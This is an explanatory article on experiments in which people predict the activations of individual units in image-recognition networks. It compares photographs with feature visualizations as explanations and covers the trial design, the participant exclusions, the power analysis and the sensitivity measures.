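# Human psychophysics tests of neuron-level interpretability in deep vision networks

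## Units, activations and why people are tested

Neuron-level interpretability research tries to find out what the individual parts of a trained artificial neural network respond to. For networks that process images, the usual method is to collect the pictures that one part responds to most strongly, look at them, and say what they have in common. Since 2020, a handful of research groups have tested this method with experiments on people. A participant studies the pictures that supposedly explain one part of a network, then predicts how that part responds to new pictures. If the explanation is good, the predictions should be more accurate than guesses.

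The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Neuroscientists call the images that make a cell fire most its preferred stimuli. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explicitly compare this work to finding the preferred images of a part of an artificial network to learn what that part does.

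### Units and activations

A convolutional network, the dominant design in computer vision during the 2010s, processes an image in layers. Each layer contains many filters, which are small patterns of weights. A filter slides across the image (or, in later layers, across the previous layer's output) and produces one number at every position, which is high where the local patch matches the pattern. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel. Experimenters usually treat a whole channel as one unit and average its grid to get a single number per image, called the unit's activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) defines its units this way.

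In an invented example, a very small channel produces the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 8 for a photograph of a parrot. Their average, 3.0, is the unit's activation for that photograph. Repeating this for five more photographs and sorting the results gives a ranking.

| Photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Parrot | 3.0 |
| Owl | 2.7 |
| Swan | 2.4 |
| Feather duster | 1.9 |
| Fern | 0.5 |
| Saucepan | 0.0 |

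The photographs at the top of the ranking are the unit's maximally activating images, and those at the bottom are its minimally activating images. Averaging discards where in the picture the response occurred, so the ranking is the same whether the 8 came from the parrot's wing or the leaf behind it.

Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into square patches (196 in a common version) and represent each patch by a list of numbers. They have no sliding filters after this first step. Some layers exchange information between patches, while others, the position-wise feedforward layers, process every patch separately with the same weights. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) took their transformer units from these feedforward layers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Each unit produces one number per patch, so the experimenter again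 needs a rule for reducing these numbers to one.

### Two ways to show what a unit responds to

The simpler way is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these natural exemplars and commonly look at the top nine. Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with this method. The search needs a large image set, and the most informative picture may not be in it. Nine images may show only one of several things that activate the unit. Photographs also contain more than one thing, so if a unit responds to a bird on a branch, the picture alone doesn't show which of the two caused the response.

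The other way is to make an image from scratch. This is feature visualization, also known as activation maximization. It starts from random noise **x**₀ and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the activation *a*:

**x**ₜ₊₁ = **x**ₜ + ε · ∂*a*(**x**ₜ)/∂**x**ₜ

For each pixel, the derivative gives how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter, and ε sets the step size. The procedure is like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

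Maximizing a unit's activation *a*(**x**) over images **x** without constraints usually produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore add a regularizer *R*, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and maximize *a*(**x**) − *R*(**x**) instead. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues whose method most of the later experiments use, sorts regularizers into families. Some penalize high frequencies directly. Others jitter, rotate or rescale the image before each optimization step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The strongest use a second network that has learned what real photographs look like. These give the most realistic pictures but make it unclear which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the second network.

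The argument for optimizing a synthetic image to activate a unit is that this should separate what causes the unit's response from what merely tends to accompany it. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of baseballs, but whose synthetic image suggests stripes.

### Why looking is not enough

The unit in the table was set up to detect feathers, but somebody who sees only its top three images will say "birds". The feather duster in fourth place is a hint, but in a collection with thousands of birds and a few dusters, it would not make the top nine. "Birds" and "feathers" would then both fit every image shown. The two readings predict different responses only for images the viewer has not seen, such as a plucked chicken or a feather boa.

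Real cases are similar. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), a paper on extracting features from networks, presents a learned group of features that consistently marks feather surfaces. The six images that activate it most show feathers along a bird's wing or body. A rival method in the same comparison produces a group described as "birds or bird depictions", especially heads and plumage. Without the marks on the images, a viewer would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

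Synthetic images do not reliably settle such questions either. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose single optimized image, with two eyes and downward curves, suggests the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues made the procedure produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better interpretation. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

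A unit often has no single right interpretation, although these examples assume one. Another unit in the same article responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds strongly to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, treat polysemantic neurons as the product of superposition and study features recovered by sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating features that share neurons. Neuroscientists report a similar phenomenon in brains, called mixed selectivity, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) takes this as a hint that the cortex may use superposition too.

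It is hard to tell by eye whether a unit is polysemantic or has a single, unfamiliar meaning. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) discusses two units that respond to a wide variety of objects and leaves three explanations open. The units may mix several concepts, be part of a code distributed across many units, or represent something abstract, such as curved lines vaguely shaped like goggles.

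### Earlier ways of judging a unit

For a long time, researchers labelled units themselves after looking at the images that activated each one most strongly. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) instead used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers saw a unit's top 60 images, each reduced to the region that produced the response. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The task also included three images that clearly did not belong, to check the workers' attention.

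A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme. In each layer, around 60% of units scored above 75%. Surprisingly, a network trained only to name scenes contained more units for objects than one trained to name objects. Precision measures only whether the images that activate a unit most strongly share a theme that a person can name. A worker who types "birds" for the feather detector and finds that all 60 images fit gives it a precision of 100%. Showing only the active region of each image makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the task has no way to detect it.

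Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the people out of the measurement. They assembled Broden, an image collection in which annotators had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions of every image above that level. They then compared the marked regions *M* with the labelled regions *L* of each concept:

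IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area covered by at least one of them, with both areas summed over the images. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that the ordering of networks stays the same under other thresholds.

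People also judged the resulting labels. Raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden's colours and textures covered too little of what those units respond to.

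One experiment in the paper bears on whether single units are worth studying. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 units of that last layer, so that every new unit was a weighted blend of the old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a network can classify from it equally well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. On this measure, the network's own units are far easier to match with human concepts than random combinations of them.

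Network Dissection's weakness is its vocabulary. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit scores badly when its concept is missing from Broden, even if the concept is obvious to people. Colin and colleagues go further, objecting that matching a listed concept is not the same as being understandable to people.

A third study from this period, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), asked people whether synthetic images for AlexNet's units looked like familiar objects. For the output units, which represent the object categories, 71.2% of the images did, but few did for the hidden units. The study also shows that a label can be a poor description of a unit's behaviour. One hidden unit counted as a butterfly detector by a standard selectivity score, but photographs of monarch butterflies produced activations across its whole range, and 72 of them (5.8%) produced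 an activation of exactly zero.

### The demand for tests that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They argued that attractive images made this worse by making people feel they understood a network, whether or not the images represented it faithfully. They wanted hypotheses that an experiment could refute, quantitative evidence instead of anecdotes, and controlled experiments with human participants for any method meant to inform people.

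Single units were one of Leavitt and Morcos's two case studies. They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which the optimal input for a unit that detects random noise may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates the unit in practice. They also doubted that individual units matter much. Other researchers had removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language network and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class, and found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary for performance.

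Experiments on people can show whether a person learns anything true about a unit from an explanation, but not whether the unit is important to the network. A person might perfectly predict the activations of a unit that the network could do without. To test importance, researchers need to intervene on the network itself, though *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses behind such work as only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

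The form of the human test came from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They observed that most evaluations of interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed several tasks to replace it. In one, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and has to say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. The reasoning is that somebody who understands a system can predict it, so a wrong prediction counts against the explanation, which is what Leavitt and Morcos later asked for.

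A fair test of whether people understand a model has to use items that were not used to explain it. Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), point to three studies that used the same items for both. Participants in such studies can do well by remembering the items.

### Psychophysics, and predicting a unit

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how perception depends on a physical stimulus. The experimenter varies the strength of a controlled stimulus and records what people do (which option they pick and how quickly) instead of asking what they think of it. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, applied these methods to explanations of an image classifier. Their 62 participants judged whether a face was angry or happy while seeing only the pixels that an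 explanation method had ranked as most important, starting with 5% of the image and going up to 60%. A better explanation should let people answer correctly sooner. Biessmann and Refiano also scored the same methods by computer alone, but those scores neither ranked the methods consistently nor matched how useful people found them, which is a decent reason to test people despite the cost.

Their study also shows the problem with testing people on a classifier's final decision. With 60% of the pixels visible, every participant named the emotion correctly. The classifier did much worse, averaging 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People can read faces without any explanation, so a correct answer about the face is little evidence that they understand the classifier. The same problem affects any model whose outputs have everyday names. Most people shown a photograph of a goldfinch, for example,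 would guess that a competent classifier outputs "goldfinch".

A unit in the middle of a network has no name, and no fact about the world settles what its activation for a photograph should be, so a participant has little to go on except the explanation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) say in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that all earlier human evaluations of explanations had dealt with final decisions, and that theirs was the first to ask people about activations inside the network. Since people can't be expected to guess an activation value like 2.7, their participants chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly.

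Some pairs of photographs test a participant's understanding of the unit better than others. A participant who thinks the unit responds to birds and one who thinks it responds to feathers will both choose a parrot over a saucepan. Only a pair that separates the two ideas, such as a plucked chicken and a feather boa, would show which participant is right.

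## How a forced-choice trial is built, run and scored

Choosing between a parrot and a saucepan is an example of what psychologists call a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). The participant must pick one of two options on every trial, so someone who guesses blindly is right about half the time.

Three experiments use nearly the same trial. Borowski and colleagues ran the original in a laboratory in 2020. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of it online with paid workers to check that the result held outside the laboratory. Zimmermann and colleagues scaled up the online version in 2023 to compare nine networks. The experiments differ in how the researchers picked the images and dealt with careless participants, and both differences affect what a score of, say, 80% means.

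### What the participant sees

In each trial, the participant sees 20 images. The nine reference images on the right activate the unit strongly, and the nine on the left are among those that activate it least. Two query images are in the centre, one above the other. One comes from near the top of the unit's ranking of images by activation and the other from near the bottom, and the participant has to pick the one from near the top. For a unit that detects feathers, the references on the right might show parrots, owls and ducks, those on the left frying pans and car doors, and the two queries a swan and a kettle.

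Each query image has its own set of numbers from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident), so a single click records both the participant's choice and their confidence in it. The computer also records reaction time. Laboratory trials had no time limit. After the click, a green frame marks the correct query, and in the 2023 version a wrong answer also produces a red frame.

The reference images are photographs or feature visualizations, depending on the condition, but the query images are always photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs as queries because people who use explanations in practice want to know how a network responds to natural inputs.

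Many networks replace negative values with zero before passing them to the next layer. Ranking photographs after this step could leave many tied at zero, with no sensible way to pick the bottom nine for the left-hand block. Borowski and colleagues ranked them by their activations before this step, so the minimally activating images are the ones with the most negative values.

Participants get feedback on every trial. In the 2023 experiment nobody saw the same unit twice, so the feedback can't teach them much about a particular unit, but it can teach them how to do the task. Lay participants in the laboratory told Borowski and colleagues that the feedback had helped them learn new strategies. The scores therefore come from people who have had some training in matching images, though not in the unit they are judging.

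### What participants are told

In the laboratory, the first author explained the task to each person before the experiment. She simplified it for lay people by calling the maximally activating images the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and the minimally activating ones its "non-favorite images", and asking which of the two queries would also be a favorite. Zimmermann and colleagues used similar wording for a related online task in 2021, with images "favored" by a machine.

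In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues went further and presented the task as matching a query to a set of reference images, so workers did not need to know how the images related to a network. The researchers also gave no hints about strategy. Telling people to look at colours or shapes, for example, could have favoured units that respond to those features.

This makes the task easy to explain, but a participant can answer correctly without any idea of what the unit responds to, just by noticing that one query looks more like the right-hand block. Participants in the laboratory reported using colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and small objects, but a correct answer doesn't show which of these a person used. Borowski and colleagues say that when they looked through the trials themselves, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image,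 and they did not know how.

### Which photographs go into a trial

The simplest trial would use a unit's nine most activating photographs as references and the tenth as the query, with the same split at the bottom of the ranking. The unit's score would then depend on a single pair of queries. If the tenth photograph happened to be unusually dark or cluttered, the unit would look harder to understand than it is.

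Zimmermann and colleagues therefore built several trials with different images for each unit. For *t* trials, they built the maximally activating side as follows.

1. Rank the photographs by activation and keep the top 9*t* as candidates for references.
2. Keep the next *t* photographs as queries.
3. Split the candidates, in order of rank, into nine groups of *t*.
4. For each trial, draw one photograph at random from each group, without putting it back, and add one of the queries.

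The minimally activating side works the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

With *t* = 10, ranks 1 to 90 are the candidates and ranks 91 to 100 are the queries. The groups are ranks 1–10, 11–20 and so on up to 81–90. Three of the ten trials might look like this (the draws are invented):

| Trial | Ranks of the nine references | Rank of the query |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 17, 21, 38, 45, 52, 69, 73, 86 | 97 |
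| B | 9, 12, 30, 31, 48, 60, 62, 77, 90 | 92 |
| C | 1, 15, 26, 35, 41, 57, 64, 80, 83 | 100 |

After ten trials, every candidate has appeared exactly once. The experimenters group the candidates to make the trials comparable. In each of these three trials, the average rank of the references is between 44 and 47. If the experimenters had dealt out the candidates in order, the references would have had ranks 1 to 9 in the first trial and 82 to 90 in the last, so the first trial would have shown much stronger examples.

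The value of *t* in the 2023 experiment is a little unclear. Zimmermann and colleagues write that they created 20 trials per unit and kept some of them for a later experiment, but they report using 100. This is almost certainly a misprint for 10, since each unit received 30 responses, three per trial. If they drew the images for all 20 trials at once, the references came from ranks 1 to 180 and the queries from ranks 181 to 200.

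Either way, the choice is between a photograph that activates the unit more than nearly all others and one that activates it less than nearly all others. Both come from the training set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. That set has more than a million images, so even rank 200 is within the top 0.02%. The experimenters chose such extreme queries because they wanted to start with the easiest version of the task, which becomes much harder with less extreme queries.

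### The 2020 version and its bug

Borowski and colleagues used a similar procedure on a smaller collection, the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. For each unit, they took the 200 most activating and the 200 least activating photographs and split each set into ten groups of 20. They then made 20 batches by drawing one photograph from every group, so that each batch had nine references and one query from each end of the ranking.

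They used batches so that the results would not depend on a few particular photographs, and because every participant had to judge the same units under three conditions (natural references, synthetic references and none), each of which required a new pair of queries. This increased variability, because different participants answered different trials.

The two procedures also differed in where the queries were meant to come from. The 2020 design took them from the most extreme group, to give participants the clearest possible signal. In the 2023 version, every query was slightly less extreme than all of its references.

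After running the experiments, Borowski and colleagues found that their code had mistakenly put every tenth photograph into the same batch instead of every twentieth. The batches therefore contained only 110 different photographs at each end of the activation range instead of 200, so most must have appeared in two batches. The minimally activating query still came from the 20 least activating photographs, but the maximally activating query came from ranks 91 to 110.

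They call the bug minor, and this seems right, because rank 110 out of 50,000 is still in the top 0.3%. The bug also affected the queries in every condition equally, so it can't explain a difference between natural and synthetic references. It did make the trials slightly harder than intended.

### Practice trials, catch trials and exclusions

Participants in the laboratory experiments sat in a darkened room and viewed a monitor from 60 cm away with their head on a chin rest. Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and Experiment II had 23, ten of whom were experts. They first completed practice trials on units that did not appear in the main part. Borowski and colleagues alternated whether participants started with natural or synthetic references, so that practice would not favor the later condition.

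Borowski and colleagues mixed catch trials in with the main trials. In each catch trial, one of the queries was an exact copy of a reference image, so anyone paying attention should get it right. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II. People who guessed would have missed about half, so the researchers kept all the data.

Experiment I ended with six repeated trials for each type of reference. Participants mostly gave the same answer when they had reference images, and less often when they had none. But many said they remembered the trials, so their consistency is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

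Experimenters can't see whether online workers are looking at the screen, so they had to rely on rules. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs before collecting data for the 2021 replication. They tested nine of the original 45 units and assigned each worker to either natural or synthetic references, which kept the task short. They chose 130 workers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. Workers did better with natural references, which was also the main laboratory result.

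For the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used Mechanical Turk again, but only accepted workers from six English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They still paid workers who failed the checks, and they recruited replacements until 63 people had passed for each model and type of reference.

| | Laboratory, 2020 (Experiment I) | Online replication, 2021 | Online, 2023 |
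|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 130 per type of reference | 63 per model and type of reference |
| Main trials per participant | 45 per type of reference | 9 | 40 |
| Responses per unit and type of reference | 10 | 130 | 30 |
| Catch trials | 3 per block, no exclusions | 2 of 3 correct | 4 of 5 correct |
| Time for the whole task | no limit | 90 to 600 seconds | 135 to 2,500 seconds |
| Time on instructions | explained in person | at least 15 seconds | at least 15 seconds |
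| Pay | €15 per hour | US$1.25 | US$2.79 |

Workers in 2023 also had to solve at least five hand-picked practice trials without a mistake. The paper gives the maximum number of attempts as two in one place and three in another. The experimenters also excluded anyone who chose the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials.

A participant who clicks at random has a 19% chance (6/32) of getting at least four of the five catch trials right. They must also get five practice trials right in a row, which happens about 9% of the time within three attempts, so their chance of passing both checks is below 2%. The 2021 replication was more lenient. It had no threshold for practice trials, and a random clicker has a 50% chance of getting at least two of its three catch trials right. A few guessers don't change the average much. If 5% of participants were guessing and the rest were right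 80% of the time, the average would be 78.5% instead of 80%.

The rules may also exclude people who are trying hard but are bad at the task. The practice trials are easy versions of the real ones, so a person who keeps failing them may be inattentive or may not see what the images have in common. This matters because the exclusions were large. Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 trials in 2023, kept 76,000 and discarded the other 43%. They rejected 10,570 responses only because a technical problem had let some workers take part more than once. The rest of the discarded responses, 35% of all those collected, failed some other check.

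As a result, the scores describe what attentive and reasonably capable people can do, and a score for everybody who attempted the task would probably be lower. The exclusions should affect comparisons between models less, because the same rules applied to all of them. Other researchers can check this because the public dataset *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) includes the rejected responses in a separate file. Its initial release had over 120,000 responses, somewhat fewer than the final count, and over 69,000 of them had passed the checks. Each response includes the choice, the confidence rating and the reaction time.

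### From answers to a score

Zimmermann and colleagues call the share of correct answers the interpretability score. If participants answer 24 of a unit's 30 trials correctly, the unit's score is 24/30, or 80%. A model's score is the average over its units.

The score doesn't include participants' confidence ratings, but they are a useful check on it. For almost all of the models in the 2023 study, participants who saw natural references were right more often when they rated their confidence 3 than when they rated it 1, so they had some idea of when they were guessing. With synthetic references, this difference appeared for at most two models.

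A score from 30 answers is not very precise. If *p* is the true probability of a correct answer and *n* the number of independent answers, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 30, the standard error is √(0.16/30) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction, so the true value for a unit that scores 80% could plausibly be from 65% to 95%.

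Thirty answers per unit are too few to compare individual units. If one unit scores 80% and another 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, which is more than the difference itself. Even whether participants understand a single unit at all is hard to tell. A unit needs at least 20 correct answers out of 30 to score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level, and among 84 units that nobody understood, about four would reach that score by luck.

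The 2020 experiment collected only ten answers for each unit with each type of reference, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points. Borowski and colleagues warn that their analysis of individual units may be noisy for this reason.

The formula also somewhat understates the standard error, because it treats the 30 answers as independent. The answers come from 30 different people, but these people saw only ten sets of images, with three people per set. If one set contains a confusing query, all three are likely to get it wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same images (an invented figure), 30 answers would carry as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to almost 9 points.

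Averages over a whole model are far more precise. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 84 units has a standard error of 15/√84, or about 1.6 points. The 2023 experiment therefore provides some evidence about the difference between two models, but little about the difference between two units.

The meaning of the average depends on how the experimenters choose the units. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have produced a sample mostly from those layers. Their method gives each eligible layer the same weight in the model's score, and a unit in a small layer is more likely to be chosen than one in a large layer.

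### How many units and how many people

The main design decision in the 2023 study was how many units to test, because that number determines how small a difference between models the experiment can detect. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out the number in advance with a power analysis, which calculates how much data an experiment needs to have a good chance of finding an effect of a given size.

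The researchers first ran a pilot study on two networks, GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The participants were the first authors and other members of the laboratory. The networks' average scores differed by 10 points, and the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of 15 points, which gives an effect size of 0.67 (10/15). The researchers also chose 10 points as the smallest difference they would consider practically relevant.

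They then set the significance level at 1%, which allowed for five tests with an overall level of 5%, and aimed for a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. A standard approximation for the number of units per model is

*n* ≈ 2 · ((2.58 + 1.64) · 15/10)² ≈ 80

Here 2.58 is the number of standard errors by which two averages must differ to be significant at the 1% level. Adding 1.64 gives the test a 95% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points. Zimmermann and colleagues planned to use a test based on ranks, because scores between 50% and 100% are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. Such a test needs about 5% more data, which raises the number to 84. The software they used, G\*Power, gave 86.

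The researchers collected 30 responses per unit to keep the standard error of each unit's score to no more than 10 percentage points. With 30 responses it is at most 9, even in the worst case of a true value of 50%. They set the number of main trials per person at 40 as a compromise. Each new participant needs time for instructions and practice, which favours long sessions, but workers who face 100 trials or more may get bored and start guessing.

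With 86 units, they would have needed 86 × 30 / 40 = 64.5 participants. They reduced the number of units to 84 to get a whole number:

84 units × 30 responses / 40 trials = 63 participants

This was for one model and one type of reference.

The design is good at detecting differences of 10 points, but by the same approximation it would detect a real difference of 5 points only about a third of the time. A result of "no significant difference" between two models is therefore decent evidence against a large gap but weak evidence against a small one.

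The real power may have been lower than planned for two reasons. First, nine models form 36 pairs, and correcting for 36 tests requires a stricter threshold than correcting for five. This is not a serious problem, because the chance of detecting a 10-point difference would be about 85% even at the strictest threshold. Second, the pilot participants were researchers who knew the task well. If scores from online workers varied more between units, with a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 15, the chance of detecting that difference at the planned threshold would fall to 72%.

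The 2023 study cost about US$12,000 in worker payments and fees, or about 16 cents for each response that passed the checks. At this rate, 30 responses for one unit cost a little under $5. Halving a unit's standard error takes four times as many responses, which cost about $19. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This is affordable for one network, but not for scoring every new version of a network during development.

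### Converting accuracy into sensitivity

Borowski and colleagues report average accuracies of 82% with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Differences in percentage points can be misleading near the top of the scale. This 10-point gain eliminates more than half of the errors, whereas a gain from 50% to 60% takes only a slight ability to tell the queries apart.

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychophysics, provides a measure that takes this into account. It assumes that each query gives the participant an impression of how well it fits the maximally activating references. This impression can vary between viewings of the same image, and the theory treats it as normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for both queries. The sensitivity *d*′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average impressions of the two queries, in units of this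 standard deviation.

The participant picks whichever query seems to fit better. The answer is correct when the impression from the maximally activating query exceeds the impression from the other one. The difference between the two impressions has an average of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the noise from both queries adds up. The probability of a correct answer is therefore Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for *d*′ gives

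*d*′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

where z is the inverse of Φ. Guessing gives z(0.5) = 0 and so a sensitivity of zero.

| Proportion correct | z | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 82% (synthetic references) | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| 92% (natural references) | 1.41 | 1.99 |

The 10-point difference between synthetic and natural references is 0.69 on this scale, almost twice the difference between 50% and 60%. Participants are about one and a half times as sensitive with natural references as with synthetic ones. Borowski and colleagues report margins of two standard errors, which are 4 points for the synthetic condition and 2 points for the natural one. The corresponding *d*′ ranges, 1.09 to 1.53 and 1.81 to 2.20, still don't overlap.

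Besides normal distributions, the conversion assumes that the noise in the two impressions is independent, that participants do not favour one position on the screen, and that they never answer carelessly. Careless answers distort high scores the most. If participants in the natural condition had clicked at random on 4% of trials, their accuracy on the rest would have been about 94%, giving a *d*′ of 2.17 instead of 1.99. The conversion also assumes that somebody who knows nothing about the unit would score 50%, although participants might do better than that from the query images alone.

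Averaging causes a further problem. The 82% combines many units and participants, and the sensitivity calculated from an average accuracy is not the average of the sensitivities. Suppose participants were always right for half of the units and right 64% of the time for the other half. The average would be 82%, and the formula would give a sensitivity of 1.29, but the actual sensitivity would be infinite for the easy units and 0.51 for the hard ones.

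## Photographs and synthetic images as explanations of a unit

Borowski and colleagues included photographs in their 2020 experiments as a simple baseline that they expected synthetic images to beat, but participants did better with the photographs.

All the units came from Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that most earlier work on feature visualization had used. It contains nine blocks, each with four parallel branches that differ mainly in the size of their filters. Experiment I used 36 random units, one from each branch of each block, plus nine that the researchers picked by hand because their synthetic images looked easy to interpret. Experiment II used 80 random units from five of the blocks.

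Participants in Experiment I scored 92% with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images, but close to 50% without references. They could therefore tell very little from the query photographs alone. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images, and they were much more often very confident.

The gap was larger in the later experiments. The margins in this table are two standard errors. The row for Experiment II covers only the trials with the same layout as Experiment I (Experiment II also varied the number and kind of reference images).

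| Experiment | Photographs | Synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Experiment I | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | 10 points |
| Laboratory, Experiment II | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | 19 points |
| Online replication, 2021 | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% | 19 points |

Accuracy with photographs hardly changed between the two laboratory experiments, but accuracy with synthetic images fell by ten percentage points. Experiment II used different units and included lay people. The lay people did about as well as the experts, so the change of units is the more likely reason for the drop. The best-known comparison, 92% for photographs against 82% for synthetic images, probably understates how much better photographs are in this task.

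### Layers, experts and hand-picked units

Photographs were better in most layers and branches. Only the first and last of the nine blocks seemed slightly harder, with both photographs and synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work best in the early layers, where units respond to simple patterns such as stripes, but found no such trend. They suspect that they should have tuned the optimization separately for each layer.

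In Experiment II, the 10 experts and 13 lay people did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. With groups this small, the test could easily miss a difference of a few points. But the lay people clearly managed the task, so the later studies could recruit participants online.

Critics of feature visualization had worried that the striking images in publications come from unusually clear units. Participants did slightly better on the nine hand-picked units than on the 36 random ones, but the difference was not significant for photographs (*p* = 0.59) or for synthetic images (*p* = 0.18). It was significant when both types of reference were analyzed together (*p* = 0.035), so there may be a small effect. But all the hand-picked units came from the same branch, which could also explain the effect.

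The researchers also showed participants photographs and synthetic images for three units and asked them to rate how well the synthetic images explained the photographs, on a slider from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The three units came from the hand-picked set, which should have favoured high ratings, but the ratings varied greatly between participants and were neutral on average. Participants rated the same units again after the main trials of Experiment II, and the ratings rose significantly for only one of the three. A few participants said the synthetic images were exhausting to interpret. People could evidently get useful information from these images without finding them intuitive. This is roughly the reverse of Leavitt and Morcos's worry that attractive images make people feel they understand more than they do.

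Some units were easy with one type of reference and hard with the other. Only four of ten participants were right on the hardest unit with synthetic images, and only four of ten on the hardest unit with photographs, which was a different unit. For each of these two units, nine of ten participants were right with the other type of reference. Some of this is luck, because these were the worst of 90 results (45 units with two types of reference), each based on only ten answers. If the difference is partly real, the two types of image carry different information, and people might do best with a mixture.

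### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

One objection is that photographs had an advantage as references because the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that they used photographs as queries because people mainly want to explain responses to natural images. They add that advocates of feature visualization consider its freedom from natural images a strength, because it should let the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If it did, people should be able to find the same thing in a photograph.

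These replies settle which images to show somebody who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs, but they don't explain why photographs work better. The reference photographs and the correct query come from the top of the same ranking, so they share both the feature that activates the unit and whatever tends to accompany that feature in ImageNet. A participant who mistakes the feather detector for a bird detector, or even a branch detector, would still choose correctly most of the time. Someone who has seen only synthetic feather textures has to find feathers in the query without those cues. Participants can therefore score higher with photographs while understanding the unit less well.

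The synthetic images also activated their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once a synthetic image matched the photographs' activation. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything, so there was no easy way to make the comparison fairer.

### Covering part of a photograph

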